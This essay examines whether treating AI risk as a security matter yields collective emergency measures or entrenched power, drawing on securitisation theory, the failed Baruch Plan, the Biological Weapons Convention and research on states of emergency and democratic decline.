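# Securitising AI Risk: Collective Emergency Measures or the Entrenchment of Power

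## What securitisation means and which outcomes are in dispute

Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival, so that people accept measures against it that they would refuse in ordinary politics. Scholars of international relations coined the word in the 1990s and have since applied it to migration, terrorism, disease and climate change. They came to apply it to AI through existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked what would follow if governments handled such risks as security matters. Doing so might lead to collective emergency measures against dangers that no state can deal with alone, or it might weaken normal politics and legitimate the pursuit of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They wrote in the summer of 2023, a few months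 after Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of AI companies to discuss existential risks.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver worked, and its followers are known as the Copenhagen School. It was a response to the many writers in the 1980s who wanted to widen the word "security" beyond armies and borders to cover poverty, human rights or the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) argued that these writers had unknowingly kept two assumptions of the old view: that security is a condition that exists before anybody talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He proposed studying how people talk about security. Philosophers of language use the term "speech act" for an utterance that performs an action, such as making a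 promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way, because a state representative who applies the word to a development claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full model in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the model's parts. A securitising actor, usually someone with office or standing, declares that something, called the referent object, faces an existential threat. The referent object is most often a state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The actor then asks for extraordinary measures outside normal rules and procedures, such as secrecy, emergency orders or suspended rights. The declaration and the request make up a securitising move, which succeeds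 if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. In a definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes, Buzan and Wæver use the word "securitisation" only for successful moves. If the move fails, the issue remains subject to ordinary parliamentary debate and public budgeting.

Suppose smoke from a coal-fired power station drifts across a nearby border and kills five people in the neighbouring country every year. That country's government will protest, and may sue or offer to pay for filters, but a minister who proposed bombing the chimneys would be dismissed. Now suppose the country with the power station fires a missile that kills five people in a border town, as many as the smoke kills each year. That evening the president (the actor) says on television that the nation (the referent object) is under attack. Parliament meets, and an air strike on the launch site is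 now seriously discussed.

Wæver's explanation is historical. Security as a field of practice grew up around contests of will between states, in which one side tries to impose itself and the other defends its sovereignty. A missile fits that pattern because it suggests an intention and raises the question of whether the state can still hold its own territory. If it cannot, every other political question becomes pointless. Nobody intends the smoke to kill. Governments also have long practice with missiles, and keep ministries, plans and weapons ready for them. Still, neither case has to be treated this way. The president could accept the neighbour's story that the missile went astray and ask for compensation, leaving the five deaths to diplomats. The environment minister could call the smoke an assault on the nation, which would also be a securitising move, but one unlikely to succeed.

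The audience is probably the weakest part of the model. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that the founders said little about it and that researchers have no settled way to tell when it has accepted a claim. There is often more than one audience. They cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in which Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but got Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough. Some scholars therefore look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers the actor, which may be quite small.

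Calling an issue securitised leaves open whether the danger is real. Wæver later described "securityness" as "a quality, not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). Traffic kills many more people than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking observes, yet governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war, while they still handle road deaths through ordinary regulation. An audience can also accept a threat that does not exist. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but the invading armies found no such stockpile. A warning that AI could cause extinction may be both a securitising move and true, although describing it as a securitising move can sound dismissive.

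According to researchers of the Paris School, an issue can also become a security matter through routine bureaucracy and surveillance, without a dramatic announcement or an audience's agreement. They study what police forces, border agencies and intelligence services do on an ordinary day, such as compiling watch lists or installing new software. Aanonsen and Knudsen, in *Riskification and the production of threat*, compare EINSTEIN, a system that detects intrusions into US government networks, with parts of Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme. They describe calculating, profiling and governing risk as the default way of providing security in both fields. Such work divides people into those who administer security and those who receive it, as LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* puts it, and for Muslim communities under surveillance, the security measure has itself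 been a source of insecurity.

In reply, the Copenhagen scholar Hansen (2011) suggests in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that a practice which seems to lack public justification may rest on earlier acceptance so complete that nobody needs to repeat the argument. This may be right for a border agency with decades of legislation behind it, but it is less convincing for a new surveillance tool that no legislature has discussed. In either case, a measure can shift power without anyone declaring an emergency.

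### Humanity in place of the state, risk in place of threat

The missile story centres on a state, as does most of the theory. Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain why in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*. States and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while speakers struggle to find an audience for claims on behalf of individuals or the whole world. Buzan and Wæver thought the gap between states and the world system deserved more attention, and they use the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on a scale above the state. Its referent object may be a civilisation, a political camp such as "the free world", or humanity, whereas national securitisation takes one state as its referent object.

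One speaker may present AI as a danger to all human beings, and another as a weapon that a rival state must not get first. The claim about humanity leads fairly naturally to mutual restraint, and the claim about the rival to speed and secrecy. Nathan Sears, the political scientist to whom Hobson and Corry were responding, based his proposal for "existential security" on the survival of humanity, and also developed a theory of why great powers so often fall back on the survival of the nation. Another difficulty is who may speak for humanity, which has no parliament to accept or reject claims made in its name. Wæver had already met this problem with societies, which lack formal representative institutions, so almost anybody can try to speak for them.

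Corry (2012) had earlier drawn a different distinction, between threats and risks, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. In this account, a threat directly causes harm, while risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. An AI system that is breaking into a hospital's network is a threat, and the lack of any reliable way to test such systems before release is one of those conditions. Corry calls the second-order politics of addressing such conditions riskification. It needs no named enemy and aims at long-term precaution. *National security risks*, a study of the British government's national security strategy, similarly contrasts defence and urgency with preparedness and prevention.

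| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A direct cause of harm, often a named enemy | Conditions that make harm possible |
| Time frame | Now, until the threat is gone | Indefinite |
| What it justifies | Defence, force, secrecy, suspension of normal rules | Monitoring, testing, preparedness, precautionary limits |
| Characteristic danger | Leaders escape the usual checks | Controls spread, and nobody has an occasion to lift them |

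Corry would object to the heading of the last column. He holds that risk politics is distinct from securitisation and has its own advantages and dangers. The writers he argues against think risk politics makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to merely hypothetical dangers. By 2023 he was closer to sharing their worry, warning with Hobson that making preparedness part of the politics of security could produce a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone originally wanted. The calmer treatment is therefore not necessarily safer, since people can at least demand that an emergency end.

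Real cases tend to mix security and risk. In *Translations of Security*, Berling, Gad and colleagues trace security to the state's management of the exception, and risk to the private, largely economic management of everyday perils. They show the two combining in Denmark on 11 March 2020, when the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced an immediate two-week lockdown against the coronavirus. Her speech looked like a textbook securitisation, with a threat to the survival of the state and a call to concentrate everything on fighting it. But she stood alongside the head of the health authority, a doctor, the chief of the national police and others, and the speech settled only a small part of what the lockdown would be, leaving agencies, companies and citizens to work out what it meant for their daily practice.

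### Wæver's case for less security

Wæver's own theory gave him reason to distrust security claims. If an issue becomes a security matter when people in authority successfully say so, they can use such claims against whatever troubles them. He wrote that power holders can always try to securitise an issue "to gain control over it", and he thought such self-serving use "cannot easily be avoided". His main evidence was Cold War Eastern Europe, where regimes tied "order" to their own survival and regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as potentially dangerous.

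Reformers in that position needed fewer issues to be treated as security matters, since they could gain little by asking for a better kind of security. Détente, the easing of East-West relations from the 1960s onward, was in part an attempt to achieve this. Western governments tried to reassure the regimes so that they would have fewer excuses for repression. In 1989 the elites themselves lost confidence, and nobody wanted to issue the call to order. Wæver interprets the collapse as a failed speech act, and the failure mattered because the long negotiation had already softened the system.

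The general remedy is desecuritisation, which means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. The Copenhagen School prefers it in the long run. Wæver applied the idea to the environment, and several of his reasons carry over to AI. He granted that the security label mobilises people, which is why campaigners like it. But he argued that polluters rarely intend the harm they do, so there is no hostile will to defeat. The label also prompts centralised state responses, which suit an invasion better than a global environmental problem, and it encourages people to look for the culprit abroad and overlook their own contribution. The fit with AI is imperfect, since some people intend to misuse AI systems and some states compete over them, but Wæver's objection about intention applies to accidents and loss of control much as it does to pollution.

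Critics answer that some dangers are too grave for ordinary politics, and a few climate scholars want securitisation for that reason. Oels (2012) reports that the Copenhagen School considers decisive action on climate change desirable but thinks emergency action would do too much political harm. She finds no evidence, however, of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures in climate policy, which on the School's definition means that the securitisation of climate change failed. Desecuritisation can also do harm. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's work on Sierra Leone after its civil war, where female ex-combatants did not get the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received.

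### Protection and entrenchment can come together

Hobson and Corry's two outcomes concern what happens to the danger and what happens to power, so a measure can do well on one and badly on the other. The "or" that joins them makes them look like alternatives.

In this dispute, a measure is *collective* if it lowers a danger that people share and binds those most able to cause it, including whoever proposed the measure. *Elite* describes the people who act, the few whose office, wealth or expertise lets them make security claims that others heed. On Wæver's account, such claims come from elites almost by definition, so showing that an elite was involved proves little. A measure is *hegemonic* if it serves the interests of a dominant state or group that presents them as everyone's. A treaty negotiated by a dozen diplomats can be both elite and collective if it binds their own governments.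 A measure with huge popular support in a powerful country may still be hegemonic if it disarms only other countries.

Entrenchment is a lasting gain in power for those who define the threat or administer the response, which others cannot easily contest or reverse. Suppose that after the missile strike the president asks parliament for an emergency law, with powers to detain suspects and censor the news, and opens talks with the neighbour. Four things can happen:

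- Protection without entrenchment: both countries pull their launchers back from the border, and the emergency law lapses after six months.
- Entrenchment without protection: the launchers stay where they are, and the president uses the law against journalists.
- Both: the border is quiet, and the president who made it quiet no longer faces any real opposition.
- Neither: parliament rejects the law, the talks fail, and the launchers stay.

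Securitisation is hard to judge when it produces both collective emergency measures and entrenched power. Someone who mainly fears extinction may accept this outcome, while someone who mainly fears domination may object that power nobody can contest is itself a shared danger. The two can easily occur together, because a danger that ordinary institutions cannot handle is a reason to build a strong one, and the people who run a strong institution have the means to keep it going after the danger has passed. The case in which neither occurs gets less attention than it should, since a failed securitising move leaves the danger in place along with the existing distribution of power.

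### Four tests

To place a measure among these combinations takes evidence of four kinds.

1. *Was the measure extraordinary?* The comparison is with what law and custom allowed before. Secrecy, emergency orders and suspended rights are the usual signs. If officials used only normal procedures, the securitising move may have failed, or nobody may have needed one. The Paris School's work is a reason to go on asking the other questions even then, because routine powers can entrench as well.

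2. *Did it reduce a shared danger and bind the powerful?* A collective measure has to do both. Reduction is hard to show when the danger is a catastrophe that has never happened, so the evidence will mostly be indirect: weapons destroyed, inspections carried out, a dangerous product withheld. Binding is easier to check. Either the rule applied to the state or company that wrote it, or it did not.

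3. *Who decided, and who could contest it?* This means finding the enabling audience, and then the courts, legislatures, other states or affected people who could say no afterwards. Access to information matters a great deal here. Hansen notes that securitisation implies a right to keep information from the public, which may then fail to withdraw a consent that it would have withdrawn had it known more.

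4. *Did it end, and who gained?* An expiry date on paper is weak evidence. Hansen distinguishes four ways in which an issue leaves the security agenda. People may stop speaking of it in security terms while the larger conflict still looms; another threat may take its place; the parties may actually resolve the danger; or the issue may drop out of public debate, along with the people it endangers. Only a resolution is an ending in the full sense. The hardest measures to undo are those that have settled into institutions, because nobody has to argue for them any more. As for gains, the things to look for are budgets, offices, contracts and legal powers that outlast the emergency, and whose hands they are in.

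## Attempts to control nuclear and biological weapons, 1942–1972

Physicists were proposing international control of atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the American bomb. He expected an arms race after the war unless negotiations began early. Bohr was making a securitising move on humanity's behalf, but the two leaders whose consent he needed treated him as a danger to the nation. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies these years for lessons on governing AI, that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact. But the president had begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill thought him "very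 near the edge of mortal crimes".

Some of Roosevelt's advisers shared Bohr's fears. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American science policy during the war, warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, and that too much secrecy might set off a race with the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually put the Soviet bomb twenty years away. People believed Groves because he controlled the secret information needed to make such an estimate, and his secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and others from arguing the point openly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

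The argument became public after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby. In a September survey, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which would study how to control the technology.

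### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The most detailed American proposal came out in March 1946. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, had a group of consultants draft it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of it because the others knew little or nothing about how a bomb worked.

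The consultants assumed that inspecting national facilities would not be enough. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the raw material that could be used to make a bomb and to have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations, using "denatured" fuel from the Authority that was supposedly useless for weapons. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no great power would be far behind.

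Denaturing was a speculative idea that never worked, and other scientists criticised the consultants for relying on it soon after the report appeared. The report also left open whether the UN would destroy the existing bombs or keep them for its own use. But Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the drafters believed in their plan. Nobody proposed a plan of comparable scope for any other weapon in the 1940s, and this one would have intruded on national territory much more than the UN Charter did.

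### What each side would have given up, and when

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the proposal. Under his version, private companies would handle mining and refining, no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack. He presented the plan in June 1946. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his own plan.

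| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | Bombs, materials and plants, in phases, once the Authority exists | Little in the early stages, its weapons only later | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What the Soviet Union gives up | Its raw materials and any bomb programme | Information about its resources first, then its veto on atomic matters and any bomb programme | The right to make or use bombs |
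| Who enforces the rules | The Authority, as owner of everything dangerous | The Authority, backed by punishment that nobody can veto | National courts, and a UN committee subject to the veto |

The order of the steps mattered most. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted information on both before the United States decided whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped after the survey, better informed and still holding its bombs. Gromyko's order put the risk on the United States, which would have disarmed within months and then depended on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations.

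People could reasonably see the same plan as protection for everyone or as a way to lock in the American lead. If all parties had completed every stage, the United States would have lost its monopoly, and the plan would have been fully collective because it bound even the state that proposed it. But if the plan had stalled early, it would have served American interests while claiming to serve humanity. Soviet officials had to judge it by how likely it was to stall, and by mid-1946 the two governments trusted each other too little to think that unlikely.

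The public dispute was mainly about the veto, which probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and no voting rule could change that. Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily to the American public that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

The evidence on motives reflects poorly on both governments. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades without one. At least one historian considers the plan a deliberate propaganda ploy. Truman's interest seems to have been real in early 1946 but gone by the summer. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb in August 1945 and wanted no foreign inspectors in the country.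 Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. Historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, so Washington's cynicism is better documented but was not necessarily greater.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

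### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress created a national atomic energy authority while diplomats were still debating an international one. In October 1945 the army backed a bill that would have given it a large part in running atomic energy, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States, a story Groves may have leaked. Support for military control then rose, and support for international control fell. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August, less than two months after Baruch's speech.

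The Act gave the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which was a defeat for the army, but it was severe in most other respects. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also created a category of secrets, "restricted data", that covered almost everything about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel, regardless of who had worked it out. A private citizen's original idea about bomb design was therefore a state secret as soon as they had it. Passing on such a secret with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

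Secrecy soon confused even the government. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, though the country would have only about seven by the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. The people who had warned about the bomb also became suspects. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin calling for international control. In 1950 the FBI opened an investigation of Albert Einstein and collected more than 1,500 pages on him.

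The Act did badly on the four tests. State ownership of a whole technology and permanent control of ideas were extraordinary in peacetime, even though Congress imposed them by ordinary legislation. They did not bind the United States, which went on building bombs. Voters and legislators fought openly over the bill, but afterwards only people with clearances could judge how officials were using it. In 1954 Congress let companies build and run reactors but kept the secrecy rules. In 1979 the government used those rules to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together from unclassified material. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information.

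A defender of the Act could argue that civilian control usefully kept the generals from running atomic policy, and that secrecy at least slowed the spread of the bomb. The second claim is hard to check. Soviet spies had been inside the wartime project, and Groves himself approved the release of an official account of how the Americans built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had the account translated and printed 30,000 copies.

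Work on domestic control also drew effort away from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, found that in 1946 American scientists worked far harder to keep the army out of atomic energy than to analyse their own government's plan for the UN.

### Biological weapons, 1969–1972

Governments made more progress in controlling biological weapons than nuclear ones. In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He extended the renunciation to toxins a few months later.

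The government's own reasons were probably more ordinary. Tucker has examined how the administration reached its decision in 1969–70 and some of the unintended consequences. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, so officers had trouble saying when they would use them. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs are also cheap, which made them attractive to poorer countries, so a nuclear power stood to gain from a world where nobody had them. National interest seems to have influenced the decision more than any appeal to humanity, though the appeal made the decision easier to explain and harder to reverse. Nixon gave the weapons up without waiting for a Soviet concession, which avoided the quarrel over sequence that had troubled the Baruch Plan.

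The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons in war. States that joined the convention also agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile them, and to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful purposes. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

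*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for checking compliance. Each state carries out the treaty through its own laws, and members hold a review conference every five years. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the great powers have a veto. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) judges the Convention "fundamentally flawed" and attributes this to compromises the great powers made to protect their own security.

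The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly enlarged its biological programme in the 1970s behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who emigrated that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The convention provided for no inspections that could have shown them it was true.

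Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, says that a disarmament treaty should at least remove the weapon's threat from the overall balance of threats. The Biological Weapons Convention failed this standard for its first seventeen years because the Soviet Union, one of its two strongest members, was violating it on a large scale. The treaty still reduced the danger somewhat, since the United States had destroyed its stocks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls the treaty remarkably durable and says its broad wording covers techniques nobody foresaw in 1972, such as genome editing, but considers its procedures for updating the rules no longer adequate.

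The Convention's results on the other tests are mixed. It involved no emergency powers and created no strong new agency, so there was little power to entrench. It bound the United States in practice but the Soviet Union only in name. The treaty also had a hegemonic side, because it took away a cheap weapon that weak states might have wanted while leaving strong states their nuclear arsenals. Most of the weaker states joined anyway, with good reason, since they were no better protected against an epidemic than anyone else.

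### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears built his theory of macrosecuritisation failure on these two episodes. In his dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), he asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity. He defined macrosecuritisation failure as a case in which someone with a legitimate claim to speak presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger" (quoted in *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin's 2024 critical essay on a plan for AI).

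Sears argued that the great powers decide whether macrosecuritisation succeeds, because no world body has the authority or means to act for humanity. When their leaders fear a rival more than the technology, the powers compete and macrosecuritisation fails. He named three conditions that affect which fear prevails, and studied them in three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

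The *stability of the distribution of power* is the condition that best fits the difference between the nuclear and biological cases. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly that might last four years or twenty, and every step of a control plan would affect who came out ahead. By 1970 both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and giving up biological weapons hardly altered the balance between them.

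*Domestic securitising actors* are the people within a country who make security claims, each with their own power and interests. In 1946, Groves and the military could use secret information and a spy scare, and the scientists could mostly only react. The American biological weapons programme had fewer powerful defenders.

*Leaders' beliefs* about the threat also differed. Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb's effects much, and thought he could catch up or rely on larger conventional forces. Truman became convinced during 1946 that concessions would not stop Soviet expansion. Nixon saw little use for biological weapons when he had nuclear weapons.

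Sears's classification of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is ambiguous. He introduced all three cases as studies of "macrosecuritization (failure)", but Deogin, summarising a longer list of ten issues from the dissertation, puts biological weapons among the "(semi-)successful" ones, along with the ozone hole, nuclear winter and nuclear non-proliferation. The definition itself is unclear. The Convention succeeded if a response need only *reduce* the danger, but if it has to *neutralise* it, the Soviet programme shows that the Convention failed. Partial success is probably the fairest description, and it fits the theory reasonably well, because the powers agreed to a ban when they had little to lose, and rivalry still left it without inspectors.

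All three conditions were unfavourable in 1946 and better around 1970, so the cases cannot show which of them mattered. The bomb was also far more militarily useful than anthrax, and one could predict both outcomes without securitisation theory by assuming that states give up only weapons they do not much want. The AI case had not ended when Sears wrote, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the atomic episode is a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the result. They recommend studying how people made decisions and putting less weight on the outcome. Sears's account of the decisions is convincing, since the records show that officials dropped international control as their fear of the Soviet Union grew.

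### The rival explanation: living with the threat

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that the obstacle is the state system itself. A warning that humanity may end treats human time as finite, but the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that the future goes on indefinitely. Constitutions, for example, have no end date, and government bonds may pay out in thirty years. Those who take the warning seriously therefore end up questioning the state system, as the scientists of 1946 did when they wanted a UN body to own every uranium mine. Officials who work inside that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, interpreting it as something humanity can live with for ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this pattern in the atomic negotiations of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992.

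The two explanations differ on what should happen when great powers get along. On Sears's account, common action should become more likely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov would still expect it to fail if the remedy threatens sovereignty. The years around the end of the Cold War, which include their climate case, are a fair test. Rivalry was fading, but governments still did not treat the climate as an emergency. The United States and Russia then cut their nuclear arsenals deeply in the 1990s, but kept enough weapons to destroy each other and never revived anything like the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. This evidence favours Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation.

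At first sight, the ozone treaty of 1987 counts against them, since the same sovereign states acted firmly on a shared danger in the same period. But that treaty required them to phase out certain chemicals, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, was even less intrusive. Perhaps sovereignty limits which remedies states will consider, and rivalry determines when they will adopt one. That would reconcile the two accounts, though a handful of cases can hardly confirm it.

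Neither account gives much weight to timing. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that uncertainty and unequal capacities make it very hard to agree on rules while a technology is new. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then economies and institutions have been built around the technology, which makes change harder. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, argues similarly that people disagreed about the threat of nuclear weapons while control was still possible, and that by the time they agreed, armies and alliances depended on the weapons.

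A forum post about the article, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, adds that deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but eventually lead to a much worse one. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to the next. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war might well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. When asked why, they tend to say that it is far in the future or that they can do nothing about it. This looks a lot like what Uchaev and Kvartalnov describe, although it comes from voters as well as officials. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes the related point that governments feel secure because of their nuclear routines and become unwilling to give them up.

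### How far the nuclear comparison carries to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The plans of 1946 also make it easier to discuss ambitious proposals today without sounding absurd.

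Most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI look harder to control than nuclear weapons. States owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead in AI. Bomb tests are detectable from abroad, and inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Governments had also seen what a bomb did to a city by the time they debated the Baruch Plan. Verifying AI is more like verifying biology than nuclear weapons, because the same building can house harmless and dangerous work, and inspectors may not be able to tell them apart. This makes the Biological Weapons Convention, which one signatory violated for two decades, a more worrying precedent than the Baruch Plan.

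The politics of bargaining carries over best to AI. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not consider any AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers accepted once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project borrow from the American programme of the 1940s, and governments now seeking an agreement have to deal with the suspicion that defeated the Baruch Plan.

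The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model for AI because it let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons. If an AI agreement also has to wait until rival powers feel equally vulnerable, those powers will probably have already built the dangerous systems, and the agreement will mostly restrain everyone else.

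## What governments did with emergency powers, 2001–2022

Governments declare emergencies at home often enough for researchers to count and compare them, whereas atomic and biological weapons supply only a handful of cases. A state of emergency shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive, and usually lets the executive suspend some rights. A declaration that takes effect is one of the clearest cases of successful securitisation. Nine in ten constitutions provide for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one or more between 1985 and 2014, as Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *This time is different?* (2021).

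### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one, after allowing for economic development, inequality and other factors. They took their ratings of democracy from the V-Dem Institute, which pools the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. Their revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent. Both versions cover the same countries and years, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on how one sets up the comparison.

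These figures are relative, so if two in every hundred democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to three and a half. But the declines that coincided with an emergency were severe. The two researchers wrote in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that 86 per cent of these declines ended in the collapse of democracy.

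The main difficulty is that governments choose when to declare an emergency. A leader who already means to jail opponents has good reason to declare one first, because it makes the arrests look legal. The data will then show an emergency followed by a decline in democracy, although the leader's plan caused both. Statistical controls for income and inequality don't capture a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem in their first title, which compared a state of emergency to a fever, a symptom of illness that can also make the patient worse. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, and his government used it to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. Turkish democracy had already been weakening for several years, and would probably have continued to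 weaken without the emergency, if more slowly.

Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, tried to avoid this problem by using differences in how detailed constitutions are. Some constitutions are detailed on every subject, so they spell out emergency powers regardless of what the current leader wants. Rooney found that strong emergency powers give democratic leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict. The method works only if a constitution's level of detail has no other connection with conflict, which is hard to be sure of.

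Researchers can also study emergencies that no leader could have arranged, such as those that follow earthquakes. In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) followed 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and separated emergencies by their stated cause. Democracy declined when the cause was armed conflict or mass protest, did not change when it was a terrorist attack, and improved by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was a natural disaster. That improvement is about seventeen times the one they found in years with a disaster of any kind, which makes it too large to take at face value. It may reflect a few countries that were becoming more democratic anyway.

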